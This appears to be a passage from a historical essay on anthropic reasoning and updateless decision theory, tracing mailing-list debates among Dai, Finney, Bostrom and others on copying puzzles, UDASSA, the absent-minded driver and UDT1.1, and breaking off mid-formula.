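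Finney objected that copying changes what money is worth, because the original may have to share their money with the clone. It could therefore be rational to accept a bet that gives the other side a profit. If the two split a $3 loss, each would lose $1.50, which is also what the original wins after tails. Someone who gave heads a probability of 1/2 could then accept the bet too, so accepting it doesn't show that the person believes the probability is 1/3.

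Commenting on Dai's and Finney's posts, Bostrom said that this depends on how clones value each other's money. If you think of your clone as another part of yourself, a dollar in the clone's pocket is as good as one in yours. He suggested looking for an example without this complication. Such an example is hard to find, because any bet offered to people who may be copies raises the question of whose winnings each of them cares about.

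Bostrom also connected the puzzle with the doomsday argument and asked for ideas about that argument's reference class. Dai thought the copying problem had an advantage because its reference class was obviously your potential clones. Bostrom disagreed, because if the experiment takes place in the real world, the class also includes everyone who isn't in the experiment. He called these people outsiders. Dai also noticed that set B implies something like SIA.

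He explained this with an example from Leslie, in which God tosses a coin in an otherwise lifeless universe and creates ten people after heads or one after tails. SIA makes heads ten times as likely as tails for anyone who exists there. Bostrom thought SIA was probably false, and without it the two are equally likely. If there are also 1,000 outsiders who exist whichever way the coin lands, the people created by the toss make up about 1% of everyone after heads, but only about 0.1% after tails. Learning that you are one of them then makes heads about 9.9 times as likely as tails, even without SIA.

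The same calculation applies to the sleeper. If the reference class includes billions of outsiders, someone who rejects SIA still ends up almost exactly at set B, and reaches set A only if the class contains no one but the sleepers.

Dai thought the outsiders were irrelevant. If you draw a ball from an urn blindfolded and learn that it isn't red, it doesn't matter how many red balls the urn held. The sleeper never thinks they might be an outsider, so the number of outsiders can't matter either, and the odds in Leslie's example should be exactly ten to one. Bostrom told Dai that this argument already assumes SIA. Bostrom would have liked to believe SIA because it would refute the doomsday argument, but it seemed to imply that you should be certain there are infinitely many observers before you know anything about the world. He asked for help answering this objection. Dai's next idea, a way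 to weight infinitely many observers, offered a reply.

### The "predictions" puzzle

In February 1998, Dai raised a related puzzle on the "everything" list in a thread called "predictions". This time a woman first sees how the coin lands, and if it lands heads, a machine then duplicates her. Dai asked what probability she should give, before the toss, to remembering heads once any copying is done.

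There are two ways to calculate it. If 100 people go through the experiment, about 50 see heads and 50 see tails. After the duplication there are 150 people, and 100 of them remember heads, so the answer seems to be 2/3. But the woman has a probability of 1/2 of seeing heads, and if she sees heads she is certain to remember it, which makes the answer 1/2. In the 1997 experiment, you could attribute the disagreement to the sleeper's ignorance of the night's events, but here the woman knows the result once the coin has landed.

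In April, Bostrom answered Dai with a more complicated case. An experimenter tosses two coins and looks only at the first. If both land heads, a machine duplicates the experimenter. If every possible outcome happens somewhere, there are five people afterwards, and each receives a card of a different colour. Suppose you have the yellow card and remember that the first coin landed heads. Three of the five people remember this, and two of those three will see heads when they look at the second coin, so your probability of seeing heads should be 2/3. With unlimited computing power, you could work out from a theory of everything what the person with the yellow card will see, and the probability would be zero or one. For Bostrom, then, 2/3 measures your ignorance about a particular person. This explains the probability after the duplication, but not what the woman should expect beforehand.

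Christopher Maloney, another list member, revived the puzzle on 4 August 1999 after reading the whole thread and deciding that nobody had solved it. In his answer about Dai's puzzle, Finney rejected the calculation that gives 1/2 because it assumes that someone who sees heads is certain to remember it later. He saw no sound reason to extend that assumption from ordinary life to copying machines.

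Finney thought people resisted 2/3 because it seems to lead to bad bets. Suppose the woman can take a bet in which she would win $10 on heads and lose $15 on tails. If the probability of heads is 2/3, the bet gains $1.67 on average. Finney said she should take it if each duplicate will receive $10. But the machine doesn't copy money, so if she gets the $10 before it copies her, the duplicates have to share it. Each then gets $5, and the bet loses $1.67 on average. Finney then replaced the money with a kiss that is worth $10 to her. Both duplicates will remember the kiss, so the bet is good even if she is kissed before the duplication.

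Maloney replied to Dai's puzzle the same day. He expected to be only one person after the duplication, so he saw no reason to care whether a copy of him had another $10. He would take the bet only if he was more likely to become one of the people who remembered heads than the one who remembered tails, but this was the probability they were trying to find. He could accept that it was 1/2 just after the toss and 2/3 after the duplication if everybody was a new random sample at every instant. He found this hard to reconcile with his feeling that consciousness is a continuous stream, and the puzzle remained open.

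### Weighting moments of experience

By then Dai had proposed a theory that does treat every instant as a separate sample. It grew out of a discussion he started on 14 January 1999. In *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) assumed that two computers running the same conscious AI program contribute twice as much measure to its experiences as one computer does. A second computer that only copies the first one's state after every step would also double the measure if consciousness depends on information, but would add nothing if it depends on computation.

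Finney first responded that the number of copies doesn't matter, only whether a program runs somewhere. Dai replied that if everything exists, this would give every conscious experience the same measure, and there could then be only finitely many experiences. Finney answered that measure might be an inherent property of a universe, unrelated to the number of copies.

Dai's solution was to weight each observer-moment by the universal distribution and to reason as if your present moment were a random draw from all of them. Finney had already suggested, in an August 1998 discussion of the doomsday argument, using the universal distribution to decide how likely different universes are. Dai's theory applies it directly to the experiences inside them. People came to call the theory UDASSA, or UD+ASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Finney presented it as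 his own view of the multiverse in *UD + ASSA* (2005) and later published a fuller account, *Summary of UDASSA*.

A program that simply counts upward is tiny, and it will eventually print every string of digits, including a complete description of your mind. The theory has to explain why this program isn't your most likely origin. Finney explained Dai's answer on 30 January 1999. The program prints your mind among an enormous amount of garbage, so you have to add the length of a second program that finds it there. Suppose the counting program takes 20 bits and the description of your mind takes a million. The second program then takes about a million bits too. If the laws of physics take 1,000 bits and finding you in the resulting universe takes 500, the total for physics is only 1,500 bits, so physics accounts for almost all of your weight.

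The same argument covers patterns that occur by chance in ordinary matter. Some selection of the molecular collisions in a vat of water always matches the firing of your neurons. But a program that picks out the right collisions would need to contain something like a full simulation of your brain, so the vat contributes almost nothing. Finney noted that this replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to a given mind. He found it odd that burying a mind in noise should reduce its contribution, because thinking seems to be an inner quality that doesn't depend on the surroundings. He also thought one could just as plausibly penalise programs for running slowly or producing a lot of output.

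In the 1997 experiment, the answer UDASSA gives depends on how the instructions for finding a person are written. The program that generates the universe is equally long for heads and tails, so only the length of these instructions matters. If they give a position in space, such as "the bed in room 1", and the two rooms take equally many bits to specify, then the three possible people have equal weights and the answer is set B. If the instructions instead say "the sleeper" after tails, and "the first sleeper" or "the second sleeper" after heads, they take one more bit after heads, which halves each person's weight there. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the answer is set A.

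*UDASSA*, an article on Issa Rice's wiki, makes the same calculation for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes up once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and forgets the first awakening. The article leaves open which way of counting bits is right. According to Finney's summary, even exact copies add to an object's measure, but this example shows that the size of the increase depends on how easily a program can find them. UDASSA restates the old disagreement as a question about program lengths but doesn't settle it.

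The theory does better with infinite universes. For an endless row of rooms with one observer in each, one standard code uses 1 bit to specify the first room, 3 bits for each of the next two, 5 bits for each of the next four, and so on. The first observer then gets a weight of 1/2, the next two get 1/8 each, and the next four get 1/32 each. The group totals are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the whole infinite row has a total weight of one.

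This solves a problem that Dai described to Bostrom in April 1999. Infinitely many people are in your situation, and each can bet $1. Some will win and some will lose, and you can't tell which group you are in. If both groups are infinite, you can list one winner for every loser, which makes the average gain zero, or list the same people with two winners for every loser, which makes it 33 cents. With the weights above, if the people in odd-numbered rooms win and the others lose, winners have a total weight of 3/4, and the bet is worth 50 cents.

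The drawback is that your room number now affects how likely you are to be there. Dai accepted something like this. According to Bostrom's reply to him, Dai saw no way round the paradox except to assume that, before any evidence, you are more likely to be near the centre. Bostrom wondered about giving each position an infinitely small probability instead, but Dai doubted that this would help, because the averages might still be undefined.

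### Can a random sample explain who you are?

Dai didn't expect the sampling assumption to predict anything. He compared it to the way a hand of cards is dealt. Once you have seen your cards, knowing how they were dealt won't help you play, though it may help explain why you have them. Similarly, Finney already knew that he was Hal Finney, but having more measure than a bug-eyed alien might help explain why he was Finney and not the alien.

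Finney replied to Dai on 27 January 1999 that he didn't seem to be a typical sample at all. Most people in the world were poor, while he lived in a rich country and had a good education. Sampling moments seemed even stranger to him than sampling people. He asked whether his consciousness was in California for an instant, then in a Roman slave, then in an alien. He also imagined having a big brain, with more measure, on half his days and a small brain on the others, and asked whether he should be puzzled on the small-brain days.

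Dai replied that any explanation of this kind will fail for somebody, and that Finney was at least not a mind that had formed briefly out of bouncing air molecules. He said that each moment of consciousness just exists, and that consciousness neither jumps around nor flows forward, though it seems to flow. He admitted that someone might prefer to keep the illusion of flow and give up explaining who and when they are. Mallah (1999), in *effective probability*, was less troubled. He thought Finney was lucky, but not remarkably so, since about a tenth of people lived in rich countries. He added that small-brain days have some measure too, so they happen, and there is nothing special about finding yourself in one.

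These replies protect the theory from Finney's examples, but they make it hard to test, since you can attribute any unlikely observation to luck. Dai's card analogy also leaves it unclear what you should do with the probabilities if the deal won't help you play your hand.

### Dai's case against his own theory

Dai eventually concluded that the probabilities were unnecessary. On 26 September 2007, he sent the list two posts explaining why he had given up UDASSA. In the first, *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), he asks you to imagine that a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and now runs you as a computer simulation. You can't escape, but the scientist will support your spouse and children if you win a game. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and you have to guess whether it landed on 0. If it did, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you before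 you answer. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so all the copies must give the same answer.

Of the ten equally weighted outcomes, one contains 91 copies of you and the other nine contain one each. The sampling assumption therefore gives you a probability of 91/100 that the die landed on 0. But if you say "0", your family gets the money in only one of the ten outcomes, whereas if you say "not 0", they get it in nine. Dai explained that he would say "not 0" because the number of copies of him doesn't affect the outcome he cares about. He thought the sampling assumption appealed to people because nobody has been able to copy minds. Without copying, the measure of your own experience is always proportional to the measure of the results of your decisions, so you can use either one.

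Finney agreed about the answer but not about what it showed. He asked why the copies had to be identical. If they ran for hours or days and turned into 91 different people, he argued, it would be compelling to think that you were probably in the larger group, yet you would still say "not 0" for the sake of your family. If people would ignore the probability even when they believed it, ignoring it in Dai's original case doesn't show that the probability is wrong.

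Dai replied that he had made the copies identical only to avoid specifying what happens if they answer differently. He accepted the rest of the objection and thought it supported him. If we end up ignoring the probability, he asked, "why bother?" He thought we could make the right choices by thinking directly about the outcomes, as he had suggested in 2001. Dai's example shows only that 0.91 is the wrong number to bet with. Finney's objection does succeed against the stronger claim that 0.91 is a false answer to the question "where am I?"

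Stathis Papaioannou, another list member, pointed out that the example depends on who gets the prize. The scientist copies you but not your family. If the scientist copied them too, or if you wanted a selfish reward that every copy would enjoy, saying "0" would reward 91 people in one case, while saying "not 0" would reward only one person in each of nine cases. Someone who cares equally about all the copies should then say "0". Bostrom had raised the same question about clones and their money ten years earlier.

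A defender of the sampling assumption can also get the answer "not 0" by changing how the decision works. All 91 copies contribute to one answer, so each can take credit for only 1/91 of its effect. Multiplying 0.91 by 1/91 gives 0.01 for saying "0", against 0.09 for saying "not 0", so the odds again favour "not 0" by nine to one. The 91 has cancelled out, which supports Dai's view that you don't need it. The figure of 0.91 also assumes that a program can pick out each of the 91 copies as easily as a single one. If it needs extra bits to do so, the universal distribution may give the copies a much smaller total.

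The second post was about the universal distribution. Its weights depend on the programming language, and Dai didn't know what could make one language the right one. The distribution also leaves out everything that no program can generate. Dai had earlier asked the list about a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no program can do. Finney (2005) acknowledged in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that the distribution gives such devices a probability of zero, so relying on it makes sense only if you are certain they can't exist.

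Dai had tried to fix this by measuring the length of an object's description in set theory instead of the length of a program. In *is induction unformalizable?*, a description that is *l* symbols long, in an alphabet of *n* symbols, adds *n*^(−*l*) to the object's weight. This covers much more of mathematics, but you still have to choose a set theory, and there might be things that no set theory can describe. He added that without the sampling assumption, there was no longer a need for an objective measure to sample from.

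UDASSA also did nothing to solve the "predictions" puzzle, because it gives every observer-moment a weight but has no rule for which moment comes after yours. Some list members therefore preferred a relative version of the assumption, in which you draw your next moment only from the possible successors of the present one. Standish said in the 2007 thread that the two versions lead to very different expectations about old age. In a quantum multiverse where some version of you always survives, experiencing being 200 years old is fairly normal under the relative version, while under the absolute version you are very unlikely to find yourself older than about 120.

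Jesse Mazer tried to combine the two versions in the same thread by comparing observer-moments to tanks of water connected by pipes. The amount of water in a tank represents the absolute weight of that moment, and the flow through each pipe represents the chance that one moment follows another. He required as much water to flow into every tank as flows out, so that the levels stay constant. For the woman with the coin, this would give 1/2, because if the moment when she sees heads is the only source of water for her two duplicates, they have to share its weight. But Mazer needed a theory of consciousness to say how similar two moments must be for one to follow the other, and he didn't have one.

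### Who still defends it

In his introduction to a later repost, *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai says that he came up with UDASSA and moved away from it before he developed UDT. In October 2007, however, Rolf Nelson called it the best solution he had seen to the problem of why we should expect the laws of physics to keep working. As in the earlier sunrise example, universes whose laws suddenly change get less weight because they take longer to describe. In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, Nelson (2007) also considered universes in which our surroundings are only a brief fluctuation in a cloud of gas. UDASSA gives us little weight in those universes because a program needs many bits to locate us there.

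Nelson also thought UDASSA might weaken the doomsday argument, since a short program can find you more easily than it can find somebody in the middle of a crowded galactic empire. He even saw the exclusion of halting oracles as an advantage, because it gives the theory a falsifiable prediction. But he also found evidence against the theory. An ordinary computer calculates events one after another, and he argued that we should see traces of this order in space and time. Instead, the universe looks much the same everywhere and in every direction.

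He was more worried about ethics. Yudkowsky had suggested that a believer in UDASSA might spend resources on building a unique arrow that pointed at them, because this would make them easier to find and so increase their measure. Dai, who no longer supported the theory, didn't think this was devastating. A believer would prefer to have an arrow, other things being equal, but might have better uses for the resources, and it wasn't clear how much measure an arrow would add. The wiki article describes a similar difficulty without arrows. If it takes ten more bits to specify your position than mine, my experiences have about 1,000 times the weight of yours, even though our minds are no different.

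Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reached the same idea independently in 2011. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* observes that people usually rely on simplicity to choose a universe and then need another principle to locate themselves inside it. Christiano proposed applying simplicity directly to experiences, so that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation behind it. When Dai pointed out the resemblance, Christiano agreed that it was the same idea and thought it a shame that the arguments weren't better known. He said the idea had cleared up some of his confusion about simulations and infinite universes.

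UDASSA can also give graded answers where other theories allow only yes or no. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and the only key is in another galaxy. The question is whether the computer is producing your consciousness. According to the wiki article, a program could find the key and decrypt the simulation, so your experiences there have some weight, but less than if the key were easier to find.

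Much of the remaining interest in such theories concerns Boltzmann brains. If the universe lasts forever after its stars have burned out, random collisions of particles will occasionally produce a brain exactly like yours, complete with false memories. Over infinite time there would be infinitely many of these brains and only one ordinary you, so by a simple count you are almost certainly one of them. The physicist Markus Müller has a related theory that starts from an observer's present state, including memories, and derives the external world from it. *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024), a set of slides on the theory, presents the "dissolution" of the Boltzmann brain problem as an example of what the theory can do.

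UDASSA's solution is to give a particular random brain far less weight than you, because specifying when and where it appears takes an enormous number of bits, far more than specifying your position on Earth. But a program can describe you on Earth and then add an instruction to find the first exact duplicate after the stars have gone out. If the instruction takes 20 bits, that duplicate has about a millionth of your weight. You can probably ignore a millionth when making decisions, but in some programming languages the instruction would be much shorter and the duplicate's weight much larger.

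## Choosing for all copies at once

The suggestion that Dai recalled in his argument with Finney comes from "no need for anthropic reasoning", his short post to the "everything" list on 15 February 2001. Dai describes an agent that asks what would happen if all its instances gave the same answer, and never asks which observer it is. An instance is one place where the agent's decision computation runs.

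### The oracle of 2001

Dai starts with a being that most proposals exclude from the reference class because it isn't conscious. Somebody has built an oracle to pursue a goal, such as maximising some definition of social welfare, by answering the questions people send it. It answers each question in three steps:

1. It simulates all possible worlds and looks for every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer this question.
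2. For each possible answer, it works out the approximate consequences for the "meta-universe", meaning all the worlds together, if all those instances gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer with the most valuable consequences.

Dai thought that conscious beings could do the same. Suppose someone has tossed a coin you haven't seen, and offers you a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. You would normally start by asking how probable heads is. Dai would instead have you consider that some worlds have heads and others have tails, and that they all contain instances of you who can't tell which kind of world they are in. If all the instances accept, those in the heads worlds gain $3 and those in the tails worlds lose $2. You then decide whether you prefer that to none of them betting.

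Jacques Mallah told Dai that this still requires knowing which kind of thought has more measure, "I saw heads" or "I saw tails". He was right, because the bet is good if the heads worlds have half of the total measure, but loses $0.33 on average if they have only a third. Mallah called these shares effective probabilities, because they are used in roughly the same way as probabilities when making a decision. Someone following Dai's procedure therefore still has to weight the worlds, though they don't have to ask "which one am I?"

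Mallah also took Gödel's theorem to mean that the oracle could never exactly model a system containing itself, so he was glad that Dai had written "approximate". He added that if the simulations were too good, they would have conscious thoughts of their own, and just asking whether to buy one can of vegetables or two could create a peculiar multiverse. Dai replied that the oracle was only an illustration, and that its builders could program it to ignore any thoughts arising in its own calculations.

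The two disagreed more deeply about what anthropic reasoning is for. Mallah thought people use it to find things out, and use decision theory to work out how to maximise utility. He agreed that decision theory might ease the reference class problem, since you can care about thoughts that belong to no reference class, but he still wanted a way to identify conscious thoughts in a mathematical model. Dai answered on 17 February that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory. He argued that if a belief has no effect on what you do, there are no limits on how you may arrive at it, and you "might as well believe anything". That is a strong claim, and someone who only wants to know where they are has no reason to accept it.

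Here is how the procedure compares with UDT1, the rule of August 2009:

| | February 2001 | August 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A question | An input, X |
| Worlds it considers | All possible worlds | A list of programs it cares about, or mathematical objects more generally |
| Where its decision has effects | At every instance that is about to answer the question | Wherever S runs on X, and wherever a result depends logically on S's output |
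| How it evaluates an option | Approximate consequences if all instances give that answer | Expected utility over lists of histories |
| What it chooses | The best answer to this question | The best output for this input |

The third row shows the most important difference. The oracle searches for instances of itself, so it would find a predictor that simulates it but might miss one that gets the right answer through a different calculation. UDT1 covers both kinds of predictor because both predictions depend logically on what S returns. In 2001 Dai had no account of logical consequences, or of logical uncertainty beyond the word "approximate".

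Dai also didn't discuss agents who have already seen the coin. In his example nobody has looked at it, so updating makes no difference. But his oracle adds up the consequences in all worlds, including those where it gets a different question or none at all. If you followed the same procedure in counterfactual mugging, with a predictor that simulates you, you would therefore pay. That puzzle, which Nesov posed eight years later, showed why it matters whether an agent updates.

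Schmidhuber replied that the post reminded him of "excellent recent work" by Marcus Hutter, who had combined the universal distribution with sequential decision theory. The resemblance is only partial, because Hutter's agent learns to predict its future observations and doesn't look for other instances of itself.

### The millionth bit of pi

In June 2002, Finney asked whether it would be better to run a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or to run it once along with a different, slightly less pleasant one. Dai compared this to asking whether we should value classical music: "You either do or you don't." Two days later, on 14 June, he realised that SSA seemed to rule out one of these tastes, and he presented an experiment to show this in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002).

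An experimenter makes a copy of you, called A1, and then copies A1 into A2, B1 and B2. The four run on separate, identical computers, and each has to guess the millionth binary digit of pi, which you don't know. Each sees a number, Y, which is the correct digit for A1 and A2 and the wrong one for B1 and B2. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, E1, and gives A2 a slightly less pleasant one, E2. The experimenter immediately halts any copy that guesses wrong, and halts the others at the end.

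If all four guess Y, A1 and A2 are right, and the result is one E1 and one E2. If all four guess 1−Y, B1 and B2 are right, and the result is two E1s. You can be certain of this without knowing the digit.

On SSA, you have a probability of 1/4 of being each copy, so

U(guess Y) = ¼U(E1) + ¼U(E2),

U(guess 1−Y) = ¼U(E1) + ¼U(E1) = ½U(E1).

E1 is better than E2, so you should always guess 1−Y. Dai proposed that you instead consider yourself to be all four copies "simultaneously" and compare the value of the pair {E1, E2} with that of {E1, E1}.

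Suppose E1 is worth 10 to you and E2 is worth 8. SSA gives 4.5 for guessing Y and 5 for guessing 1−Y. If the value of a pair is the sum of its parts, {E1, E2} is worth 18 and {E1, E1} is worth 20. These are four times the SSA figures, so the two methods agree. But you might think an exact repeat of E1 adds only 3. Then {E1, E1} is worth 13, and guessing Y is better. Dai concluded that SSA is only an approximation, which works when the total value of different copies' experiences is the sum of their separate values.

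Standish told Dai that he found it very hard to see how the value of the pair could be anything but the two separate values weighted by their probabilities. He argued that having two different experiences is better only if you still have the first when you get the second, and no copy ever has both.

Finney reached a similar conclusion in stages. He thought, though he wasn't completely sure, that no rational person would prefer a 50% chance of E1 and a 50% chance of E2 to the certainty of E1. If the universe splits so that both outcomes happen, he argued, the people in each branch have the same information as they would in a single universe, so they should have the same preferences. And if copies never interact, they might as well be in separate universes. Your twentieth apple is worth less than your first because you are sick of apples by then, but across 20 separate universes, someone who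 likes apples best should eat an apple in each.

Dai accepted the first stage and rejected the second. We can't observe other branches, but we can use a theory to work out what happens in them, and he thought this could change what we value here. He had already told Finney that decision theory had developed by removing unnecessary restrictions on what people may want. The earliest theories, for example, had people maximise money. Finney's argument makes a good case for adding up the values of separate lives, but it doesn't show that somebody who wants variety among their copies is mistaken.

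Dai gave up one of his supporting arguments, that evolution would favour a taste for variety because copies with different experiences would have more knowledge and skills between them. He now agreed that this works only for copies in the same universe. In a postscript to the same message, dated 27 June, he retracted the whole claim that SSA was incorrect. He thought he had just been using it incorrectly.

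### A television and a stereo

*SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002), posted on 15 July, gave the explanation using prizes instead of experiences. Dai had switched to prizes the day after his original post, when he noticed that the copies could be winning things for the original person. You might prefer a television to a stereo, but prefer one of each to two televisions. Standish's objection doesn't apply to prizes, because one person gets both.

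In the July version, two copies of a person called S each choose option 1 or option 2, without knowing which copy they are:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's choice wins S | A good television | A worse television |
| Copy B's choice wins S | A stereo | A good television |

Finney asked Dai why the copies should care what S wins. A day later he told Dai he now took the utilities to be the copies' own. Each copy values S's prizes, and because the copies are identical, they all value the prizes equally.

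Suppose that, on its own, the good television is worth 60, the worse one 55 and the stereo 40. Using SSA as he had in June, Dai would have calculated an average of 57.5 for option 2 and 50 for option 1. But the prizes come in pairs. Suppose also that the stereo works properly only with the good television, so that the pairs have these values:

| What S gets | Value |
|---|---|
| Good television and stereo | 100 |
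| Two good televisions | 82 |
| Good television and worse television | 80 |
| Worse television and stereo | 70 |

If both copies choose option 2, S gets 80, and if both choose option 1, S gets 100. Dai now thought that his mistake had been to leave out game theory, which he needed because two people were making decisions that affected each other. If you expect the other copy to choose option 1, choosing it yourself gives 100. Switching to option 2 gives 70 if you are A and 82 if you are B, or 76 on average. Option 1 for both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their own choice alone. (Dai's text twice has "option 2" where his reasoning requires option 1.)

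With these numbers, both copies choosing option 2 is also an equilibrium, since it gives 80 and switching alone gives 76. Dai answered that the copies could coordinate on the better equilibrium, either by agreeing beforehand or implicitly. SSA therefore gives the right result, but only with an agreement. His earlier method doesn't need one, because someone who considers themselves both copies has a single choice between 100 and 80.

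He rejected that method because of what he called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners, A and B, each get one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither remembers which prisoner they are. If you consider yourself to be both, you cooperate, which Dai thought contradicted our intuition. Under SSA with game theory, if you expect the other to cooperate, defecting cuts your sentence from a year to three months whichever prisoner you are, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

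This objection is weaker than it seemed to Dai in 2002. Hofstadter (1985) had argued in *Metamagical Themas*, in his essays on what he called superrationality, that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. UDT1 also leads exact copies to cooperate when they receive the same input. If two prisoners have forgotten who they are and reason identically from the same information, it is hard to see how one could defect without the other.

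The example does show, though, that the method requires all the instances to want the same thing. The copies in the television game all want S to have good prizes, but each prisoner wants a short sentence for himself. A prisoner who is both A and B has no separate self to favour. UDT1 meets the requirement by giving the algorithm one utility function over the complete histories of its programs, whichever instance is choosing. In 2002 Dai kept the game theory, and that August he made equilibrium the basis of a more general framework.

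### Values that depend on each other

Dai returned to the subject on LessWrong in June 2009, two months before he published UDT1. His post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* is about the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind expected utility. Under this axiom, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C". C shouldn't affect your preference, since you get it in the same cases either way. This seems reasonable if *p* is the probability that a certain world is the actual one, since it's hard to see why your preference in that world should depend on what would have happened in a world that doesn't exist.

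Dai thought the axiom made no sense for indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are, because the axiom's outcome C also happens to somebody elsewhere in the same world. In his example, somebody copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, so you press button C.

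To see why this is a problem, suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and each is equally likely to be it. Whichever button you both press, your chance of getting a working vaccine is 1/2, so if you calculate each button's value for each person separately and take the average, all three buttons come out equal. But A and B each carry a 50% chance that neither of you is protected, while C always protects exactly one. You can see C's advantage only by considering both people together, and then the probability of being the original no longer matters.

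Dai had searched for earlier work on the question and found none, so he wondered whether he was the first to notice it. In his pi experiment, the value of E1 for one copy already depended on what another copy experienced, just as the value of vaccine A depends on what the other person gets. In August he allowed for this in UDT1, whose utility function applies to a whole list of histories, so the value of what happens in one program can depend on what happens in the others.

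Nesov replied that the problem wasn't limited to indexical uncertainty. He wanted an agent to compare whole strategies, so that there is "only one global decision" and each action is part of it. The agent's uncertainty about where it is then restricts its strategy, since it has to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart. UDT1 didn't fully adopt this proposal, because it compares outputs for a single input.

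### The absent-minded driver

On 16 September 2009, a month after introducing UDT1, Dai applied it to a problem that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published in 1997. A driver comes to intersection X, where exiting is worth 0 and continuing leads to intersection Y. At Y, exiting is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. The driver can't tell the intersections apart or remember passing one.

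Before setting out, the driver can choose a probability *p* of continuing at each intersection. The average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. The driver then averages 4/3, while always continuing pays 1 and always exiting pays 0.

But the best probability seems to change once the driver is at an intersection. A driver who follows this plan reaches X on every trip and Y on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of the intersections they reach are X. The expected payoff is 4*p* − 3*p*² from X and 4 − 3*p* from Y. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*², which is highest when *p* is 1/3. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to abandon the plan, but drivers who switch to 1/3 at both intersections get an average payoff of only 1.

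This calculation varies *p* but holds the chance of being at X fixed at 3/5, even though that chance depends on *p*. In the comments on *The Absent Minded Driver*, Dai's post about the problem, a reader, pengvado, replaced 3/5 with 1/(1 + *p*). The expected payoff becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. That value is still wrong, and drivers who use it average about 1.28. Pengvado explained that the formula counts a trip twice if the driver passes both intersections, even though the driver receives only one payoff.

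The numerator is double the payoff for a trip, because every trip that pays anything passes both intersections. Doubling doesn't change the best *p*, but dividing by 1 + *p*, the average number of intersections per trip, does. The division gives an average payoff per intersection, but the driver gets paid per trip.

In a draft paper, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) had traced the paradox to the "thirder" view of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which counts every awakening equally. He argued that the paradox disappears on the "halfer" view. A halfer doesn't change the probabilities of complete trips on reaching an intersection, so the expected payoff is still 4*p* − 3*p*².

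In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry also denied that there was a paradox, but they kept the probability of being at X. Their driver controls only the present choice and takes the choice at the other intersection as given. If *p* is 2/3 there, continuing is worth 2 on average at X and 1 at Y, or 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 overall. Exiting is worth 0 at X and 4 at Y, which also averages 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

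This is the method Dai had used for the television and the stereo, with each intersection as a player. It has the same weakness, since a choice can be stable without being the best available. It may also fail to give an answer. If the driver can't choose at random, no choice is stable, even though the best plan is to continue and collect 1. Exiting looks better to someone who always continues, and continuing looks better to someone who always exits.

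Dai asked why Aumann and colleagues hadn't told the driver to remember the original plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and follow it. One of his guesses was that this solution ignores the probability of being at X, which intuitively should play some role. Another was that they wanted a theory for humans, who would find the solution too alien, and weren't thinking of an AI that can adopt any decision theory. In this problem, UDT amounts to following the original plan. Dai was again recommending the idea of being all your copies at once, which he had given up seven years earlier.

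Some readers still wanted a rule that made sense of the driver's beliefs as well as getting the payoff right. One later commenter argued that "I'm at X and not at Y" isn't a proper event, and so can't be assigned a probability, because on some trips the driver passes through both. That would explain why UDT doesn't need such a probability.

### From outputs to policies

Dai added a UDT1 solution to the post. Because the driver may choose at random, S receives a random string at each intersection, and it maximises the average payoff by returning "EXIT" for 1/3 of the possible strings. S also has to settle which strings make up that third, but UDT1 chooses an output only for the string it has received, and the best output depends on what S returns for all the others. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best overall pattern.

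On 19 February 2010 he published a case in which it apparently doesn't. Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

Suppose S receives the input "1". The result of returning A depends on what S returns on "2", where it faces the same problem in reverse. If S expects both copies to choose the same letter, A and B are both worth nothing. If it expects the other copy to be equally likely to choose either letter, A and B are each worth an average of $10 in total. A and B tie in both cases, so if S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

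Dai's revised rule, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares policies, meaning complete rules for what to return on every possible input. There are four:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

There is a tie here too, but now it does no harm. Both copies do the same calculation from the same starting point, so if they break the tie alphabetically, they both settle on "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy looks at its number only after this, and returns the corresponding letter.

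McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both rules formally. In UDT1, the probability of a list of histories, E, depends on the input, X, and on the output the agent is considering. In UDT1.1 it depends on the whole policy, *f*, so the agent gives each policy a value of

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

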